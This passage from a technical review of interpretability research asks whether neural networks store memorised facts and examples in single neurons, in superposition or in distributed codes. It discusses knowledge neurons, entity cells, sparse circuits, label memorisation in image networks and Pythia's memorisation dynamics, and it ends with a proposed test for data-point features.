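In the addition experiments, wider networks needed less data before they switched from memorising examples to using a rule. If crowding caused the switch, they should have needed more, because they have more room for examples. Crowding does seem to matter in the smallest networks, which could not memorise the whole training set and sometimes generalised as a result. But it can't be the general explanation, because larger networks lost memorised answers that they had enough capacity to keep.

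Superposition could still affect the outcome by increasing the size of the weights that memorisation needs. In the polygon solution for the two-dimensional toy network, for example, the weights have to grow with the number of stored examples to keep neighbouring examples apart. The explanation based on competition between circuits requires this kind of growth. Huang and colleagues measured total weight size but not interference, so their results do not show whether shared neurons cause the growth in networks that grok. At present, superposition explains how a layer with too few neurons can hold both rules and examples. The shift from one to the other during training seems to depend more on the size of the weights each solution needs, how quickly training finds it and how often the data repeat.

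## Do trained language models keep memories in single neurons?

Dai and colleagues applied the one-concept-per-neuron view to language models through the idea of a "knowledge neuron". Their paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), describes a way to score how much each neuron contributes when a model fills in the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Suppressing the neurons identified for a fact made the model express it less strongly, and amplifying them made the model express it more strongly. The same neurons tended to be active on ordinary text that expressed the fact. In two preliminary case studies, Dai and colleagues also tried to update or erase facts by changing these neurons.

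These results are consistent with each fact having its own place in the network, but they don't establish it. Dai and colleagues left open how the neurons for a fact interact and whether a model can use what they store for reasoning. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether these neurons have much to do with knowledge. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely may store the fact, favour city names in general, or pass on an answer that earlier layers found.

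### Cells for famous names

The best recent evidence that language models keep memories in single neurons concerns names. Dai and colleagues had looked for neurons that respond to rewordings of one fact, whereas Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or work, whatever the question about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cells of neuroscience.

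They chose 200 popular entities, including 48 people and 82 places, and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each prompt, they recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a value z, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Each neuron then received the score

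S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with an average z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, it scores only 10. The highest-scoring neuron is the candidate cell for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers and about 7 billion parameters, 198 of the 200 candidates were in the first six layers.

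Some neuron will always rank first for an entity, so Yona and colleagues had to test whether the model used the top-ranked neurons. They multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. A factor of −3 reverses the activation and triples its size. When they set the factor to −3 for the Barack Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the test because suppressing them substantially impaired recall of their own entity without disrupting the model more generally.

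For the activation test, the researchers replaced the name in each question with X, so "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" became "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the hidden vector at X to an average over entities, then activated the Obama cell at that position. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The test used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present. With the right cell active, the model answered 63.3% of them. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's cell, it answered 1.8%, or two questions. Activating a single neuron recovered answers for 41 of 79 entities, and activating several raised this only to 42.

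The neurons did not depend on one exact spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several scripts. Further training to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. The concept version of the one-concept-per-neuron view therefore looks close to right for many famous names in this model.

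Both tests used strong interventions, however. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1 to the model's recognition of Obama. Deleting one leaves 9, but multiplying it by −3 leaves 9 − 3 = 6, as if four neurons were missing. The suppression test therefore can't distinguish a cell that carries the whole signal from one that carries a large part of it. In the activation test, Yona and colleagues set the cell to

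m + α(v − m),

where m is its value in the average vector and v is its value when the name is present. They tried nine values of α between 1 and 200 for each entity and kept the best, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. With a large α, one neuron can do work that several neurons normally share. Starting from the average vector also helps, because the cell only has to indicate which entity X is, not that X is an entity at all.

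Some pairs of entities on the published list share a neuron, such as Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each of these pairs end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured the activations at that word. Some neurons may therefore respond to a word rather than to the thing it names, although Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. A neuron that is selective among 200 names may also respond to unrelated text, as the baseball neuron in Google DeepMind's athlete study did.

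The choice of popular entities also matters, because common features had their own neurons in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, while rare ones shared. Qwen2.5-7B has almost 19,000 feed-forward neurons in each layer, or about 114,000 in the first six, which is enough for 200 famous names but probably not for every person, place and film in its training text. Superposition is therefore compatible with dedicated neurons for the most common names. A search that ran from famous names to obscure ones would be more informative. If every entity has its own neuron, the search should keep finding a new one for each name. Under superposition, more obscure names should increasingly share neurons, or have no single neuron that matters much.

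The effects were also weaker in other models. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed each test. The activation test allowed up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed the suppression test | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a cell also affected recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, gave weaker results too. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may partly explain this, and they warn that ranking neurons one at a time can miss information encoded across several neurons.

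They describe a cell as an access point through which the model reaches facts about an entity that are distributed over other parts of the network. They do not claim that the cell itself contains those facts. A model could recognise Michael Jordan with one neuron and use different neurons to look up his sport and his birthplace. This may be why the athlete study, which examined a different model, found no neuron that mattered for all the facts about him.

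### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a model needs for a whole task. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top-ranked ones at their actual values and set all the others to their averages. The neurons they kept form a circuit. If p is the model's average preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, then

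faithfulness = [p(circuit) − p(none)] / [p(all) − p(none)],

where p(none) is the preference when every neuron has its average value. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well on its own as the whole model. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and keeping everything else. If the circuit includes all the neurons that matter, the same ratio should then be close to 0.

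About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, came close to perfect on both measures. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the task uses very few of them. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder latents were no smaller. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the output of each feed-forward layer instead of the activations of its neurons. Each output value mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer, and circuits built from these values were about 100 times as large. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the rest of the difference.

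Researchers can trace a computation through a few hundred neurons without training a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly and may find the wrong features. This is a good reason to use neurons as units of analysis. But a small circuit shows only that a task uses few neurons, and those neurons may also serve other tasks. In the toy network where ten rare features shared five neurons, a circuit for one feature would contain two neurons, each of which helped represent four features.

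Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects and selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: six neurons related to capitals, six to states, two to Dallas and two to Texas, while four promoted the name of some capital and three promoted "Austin". Some descriptions did not match their group. One of the Dallas neurons responded mainly to Houston, and one of the Austin neurons was associated with words ending in "un".

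Changing the activations in any group of neurons except the one for states changed the model's top answer. For instance, when Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. A single neuron from the group that promotes capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So one neuron can determine the outcome of a step even when several neurons represent the concept.

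### Memorised labels in image networks

Names and grammar recur throughout a model's training data, so memorised examples are a more direct test of the lookup-table version of the view. Researchers have studied these examples most closely in image networks trained with some deliberately wrong labels. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) changed 10% of the training labels to an incorrect class.

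Earlier work had placed such memories in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer to its initial random weights and retraining it only on the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer's new weights had never been trained on those images. The other layers must have kept enough information to recover the memorised labels.

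They then searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would change the network's answer for a given image. In convolutional networks they removed whole channels (feature maps), which earlier deletion studies had also treated as neurons. Removing about five was often sufficient for memorised images, roughly a third of the number needed for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over several layers. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons often determines whether the network remembers an example.

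Many memorised examples must share neurons. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 5,000 training images had wrong labels. If each depended on five channels of its own, the network would need 25,000 channels, but a nine-layer network of the usual design has only a few thousand. A memorised label may also be easy to dislodge because it contradicts what the network has otherwise learned about similar images. If so, the small number of neurons needed to dislodge it partly reflects how fragile the label is, rather than how compactly the network stores it.

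The training updates also suggest that mislabelled and correctly labelled images affect the same weights. While the networks were memorising the wrong labels, the updates from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions. For most of this period, the cosine of the angle between them was below −0.75 in every layer, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Maini and colleagues caution that they measured this for whole layers, so it may not hold for each neuron.

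A network can also be trained to store its memories in separate neurons. One experiment used a version of dropout, a training method that switches off some neurons at each step. Some neurons stayed active for every image, while the rest were active only for the particular images assigned to them. Switching off the assigned neurons after training reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0.1% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Accuracy on correctly labelled images fell only slightly, and the ones the network now got wrong tended to be atypical or ambiguous. This is only weak evidence about where ordinary training stores memories, because ordinary training doesn't assign neurons to particular images.

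### Memorised text in Pythia

The Pythia models are convenient for studying memorised text because their training data and many intermediate versions are public. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, chose sequences that a model could continue exactly for 32 tokens when given the first 32. They call a sequence recited if it occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollected otherwise. For comparison, they used frequent and rare sequences that the model could not continue exactly. Each of the four groups contained 32 sequences.

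At each saved version of the model, they simulated a training step and split the resulting change in a sequence's loss into contributions from different parts of the update. Each contribution has the form

change in loss = −|Φ| |u| cos(Φ, u).

Here Φ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the step. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The vector u is the part of the update that training subtracts from the parameters. The update helps the model predict the sequence if the cosine is positive and causes forgetting if it is negative.

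For updates from the sequence itself, the cosine averaged between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones through most of the later training of the 1-billion-parameter model. It was about 0.18 for sequences the model did not memorise, so the updates from memorised sequences pointed more directly towards remembering them. For updates from other training data, the cosine was negative for recited sequences and close to zero for recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that frequent sequences need repetition because other training keeps overwriting them, whereas rare memorised sequences lie in directions that other training hardly disturbs.

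The sequences that the model failed to memorise also had a near-zero cosine, so this result is weaker evidence of directions reserved for memories than it may seem. In a space with a billion dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a direction can be undisturbed without being reserved for a memory. The result is consistent with a network that stores many items along slightly overlapping directions. But the cosine compares directions in the space of all parameters, whereas data-point features are directions in a layer's activations.

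Some of the recollected sequences may not be rare. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to classify sequences by the attention patterns they produced in three larger Pythia models. When the groups were non-memorised sequences, memorised sequences that are largely guessable from the prompt, and other memorised sequences, the classifiers had an F1 score of at least 89% for every group. The F1 score combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms. When rare memorised sequences formed a separate group, as in Eichin and colleagues' scheme, the lowest F1 score was 64.7%.

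Dentan and colleagues doubt that memorising a sequence after a few exposures is a distinct process. They cite Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that most such sequences have near-copies in the training data or follow a template. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and sequences with internal repetition, but they counted only exact copies of each continuation, so their counts leave out near-copies. However, Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention, so they would have missed differences in the feed-forward layers.

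Eichin and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the memories. They ranked parameters by how much each had helped the model learn the memorised sequences, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing only about one in 50,000 of the parameters outside the embedding table stopped the model from reproducing any of the sequences. The loss on the comparison sequences rose by less than 0.1.

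Eichin and colleagues deleted one in 50,000 parameters, or roughly 16,000, for 64 memorised sequences. A feed-forward neuron in this model has 2,048 incoming and 2,048 outgoing weights, so 16,000 parameters would make up only about four complete neurons. Most of the deleted parameters were in the attention layers. The experiment shows that a small set of parameters is necessary for recall, but it doesn't support the idea that each sequence has its own neuron. Because the parameters for all 64 sequences were deleted together, it also doesn't show whether each sequence depended on different ones.

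Exact recall is also a very sensitive test. If an intervention leaves a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 32 in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%. A modest disturbance can therefore look like the complete loss of a memory. Loss rose only slightly on the comparison sequences, which makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the model may still reproduce many tokens of a memorised sequence that fails the test.

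Another experiment shows that such losses can be misleading. After a single attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention layer) in the first layer was set to zero, the model could reproduce only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence. That head is unlikely to store all the lost passages. More plausibly, it supplies something the model needs to recall any of them, and Eichin and colleagues also interpret it as part of a shared mechanism. Removing it affected other text too, raising the loss on the comparison sequences by about 0.25. They found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

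Stoehr and colleagues had earlier found an attention head with a similar role in a different small model. According to Dentan and colleagues, 54% of their samples were snippets of code, whose strict syntax makes much of the continuation guessable. They found that guessable sequences depended mainly on lower layers, while other memorised sequences produced distinctive attention patterns in the upper layers. Eichin and colleagues found most of the learning of memorised text in the lower layers, even after removing code. The two results are hard to compare because Dentan and colleagues studied attention patterns in the finished model, while Eichin and colleagues studied the effects of training updates. Eichin and colleagues also note that Chang and colleagues have questioned whether existing methods for locating memories are reliable.

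Huang, Yang and Potts propose that a memorised passage has no single location in the model. As Dentan and colleagues summarise it, some groups of tokens in the prompt act as triggers. The model's lower-layer representations of these triggers encode a few important tokens of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. On this account, recalling a passage takes many pieces of stored information and abilities the model also uses for new text.

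The timing in Pythia also suggests that memorisation and generalisation develop together. By step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the rate for the comparison groups. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time.

### Directions that few examples use

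Some researchers look for memories in combinations of weights instead of single neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated memorised information from general information by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorised example, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change in the weights along them ruins the memory. But these directions differ from one example to the next. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one example in a million and zero for all the others has an average curvature of only 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. Averaging over a large dataset therefore makes the directions used for single memories look flat compared with those used for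 many examples.

Merullo and colleagues estimated this average separately for each weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers. They collected statistics on the values entering the matrix and on the gradients at its output, and used them to split the matrix into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the curvature of component (i, j) approximately λᵢμⱼ.

Each vⱼ is a direction in the inputs, and μⱼ measures how strong the inputs typically are along it. Each uᵢ is a direction in the outputs, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss typically depends on it. Cᵢⱼ is the amount of the component that maps vⱼ to uᵢ in W. Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature and removed the rest.

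The researchers applied the method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. At one point in layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. A similar pattern appeared in an image network that had memorised random labels for a tenth of its training images. Removing the flat components from the language model greatly reduced its recitation of memorised passages, including ones they had not targeted.

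The same edit consistently damaged factual recall and arithmetic, but not logical reasoning or answering questions from a text in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic depend on specialised directions that few other inputs use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular question.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) also reports a partial separation between recall and reasoning. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the components most active in recall lowered factual accuracy by about 15% and hardly affected reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components had the reverse effect. The evidence is limited because the study used only 60 questions, and the linguistic puzzles among them differ from simple factual questions in much more than the need to reason. About a third of the feed-forward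 neurons met the study's criteria for specialising in one type of task, so this specialisation is very different from one neuron per fact.

The components that Merullo and colleagues removed generally involve all the neurons in a layer, because uᵢ and vⱼ can point in any direction. Their results therefore favour distributed storage, as they say themselves. Memorised and ordinary text also both activate flat and steep directions, differing only in degree. But the method can't show superposition, because it always produces component directions at right angles to one another, and exactly as many components as weights. If a layer stored more examples than it had dimensions, along overlapping directions, the method would still divide it into components that do not overlap.

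### How to test for data-point features

None of these studies shows that a trained language model stores data-point features in superposition. To show this, a study would have to find a layer with more training examples than dimensions, where each example has its own direction, and then show that the model uses these directions to recall the examples.

Researchers could run the test on a GPT-2 model of width 768, which has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They would add 50,000 random sequences to its training text, repeating each one often enough for the model to memorise it, and train a second model without them. If the sequences were like those Morris and colleagues used, and the model stored as many bits per parameter as theirs did, all 50,000 would take up only about a tenth of its capacity.

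A lookup table with one sequence per neuron could not hold all the sequences, so this version of the one-concept-per-neuron view would probably fail here, as it did for the smaller networks of Morris and colleagues. The test is more useful for distinguishing superposition from other distributed codes.

If data-point features are in superposition, each memorised sequence should shift the activations of some layer in a different direction. Deleting one neuron should slightly weaken the model's recall of many sequences. Removing one sequence's direction should erase the model's memory of that sequence and, among the others, most affect those whose directions overlap most with it. This pattern would be better evidence than the overlaps alone, because random directions in 768 dimensions also overlap. Researchers would need to compare the results with a second model that had not trained on the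 sequences, because unusual inputs stand out even in networks that have never seen them, as Hobbhahn found with handwritten digits. If they used a sparse autoencoder to find the directions, they would also have to check that the autoencoder had not memorised the sequences itself.

The trigger account, by contrast, predicts that if a model recalls a passage through several triggers, removing any single direction should not erase the whole passage. Removing the direction for one trigger should change a few tokens of the continuation, but the model should still be able to produce much of the rest. Ordinary prose would test this better than random sequences, because the model can't use its knowledge of language to fill gaps in a random sequence.
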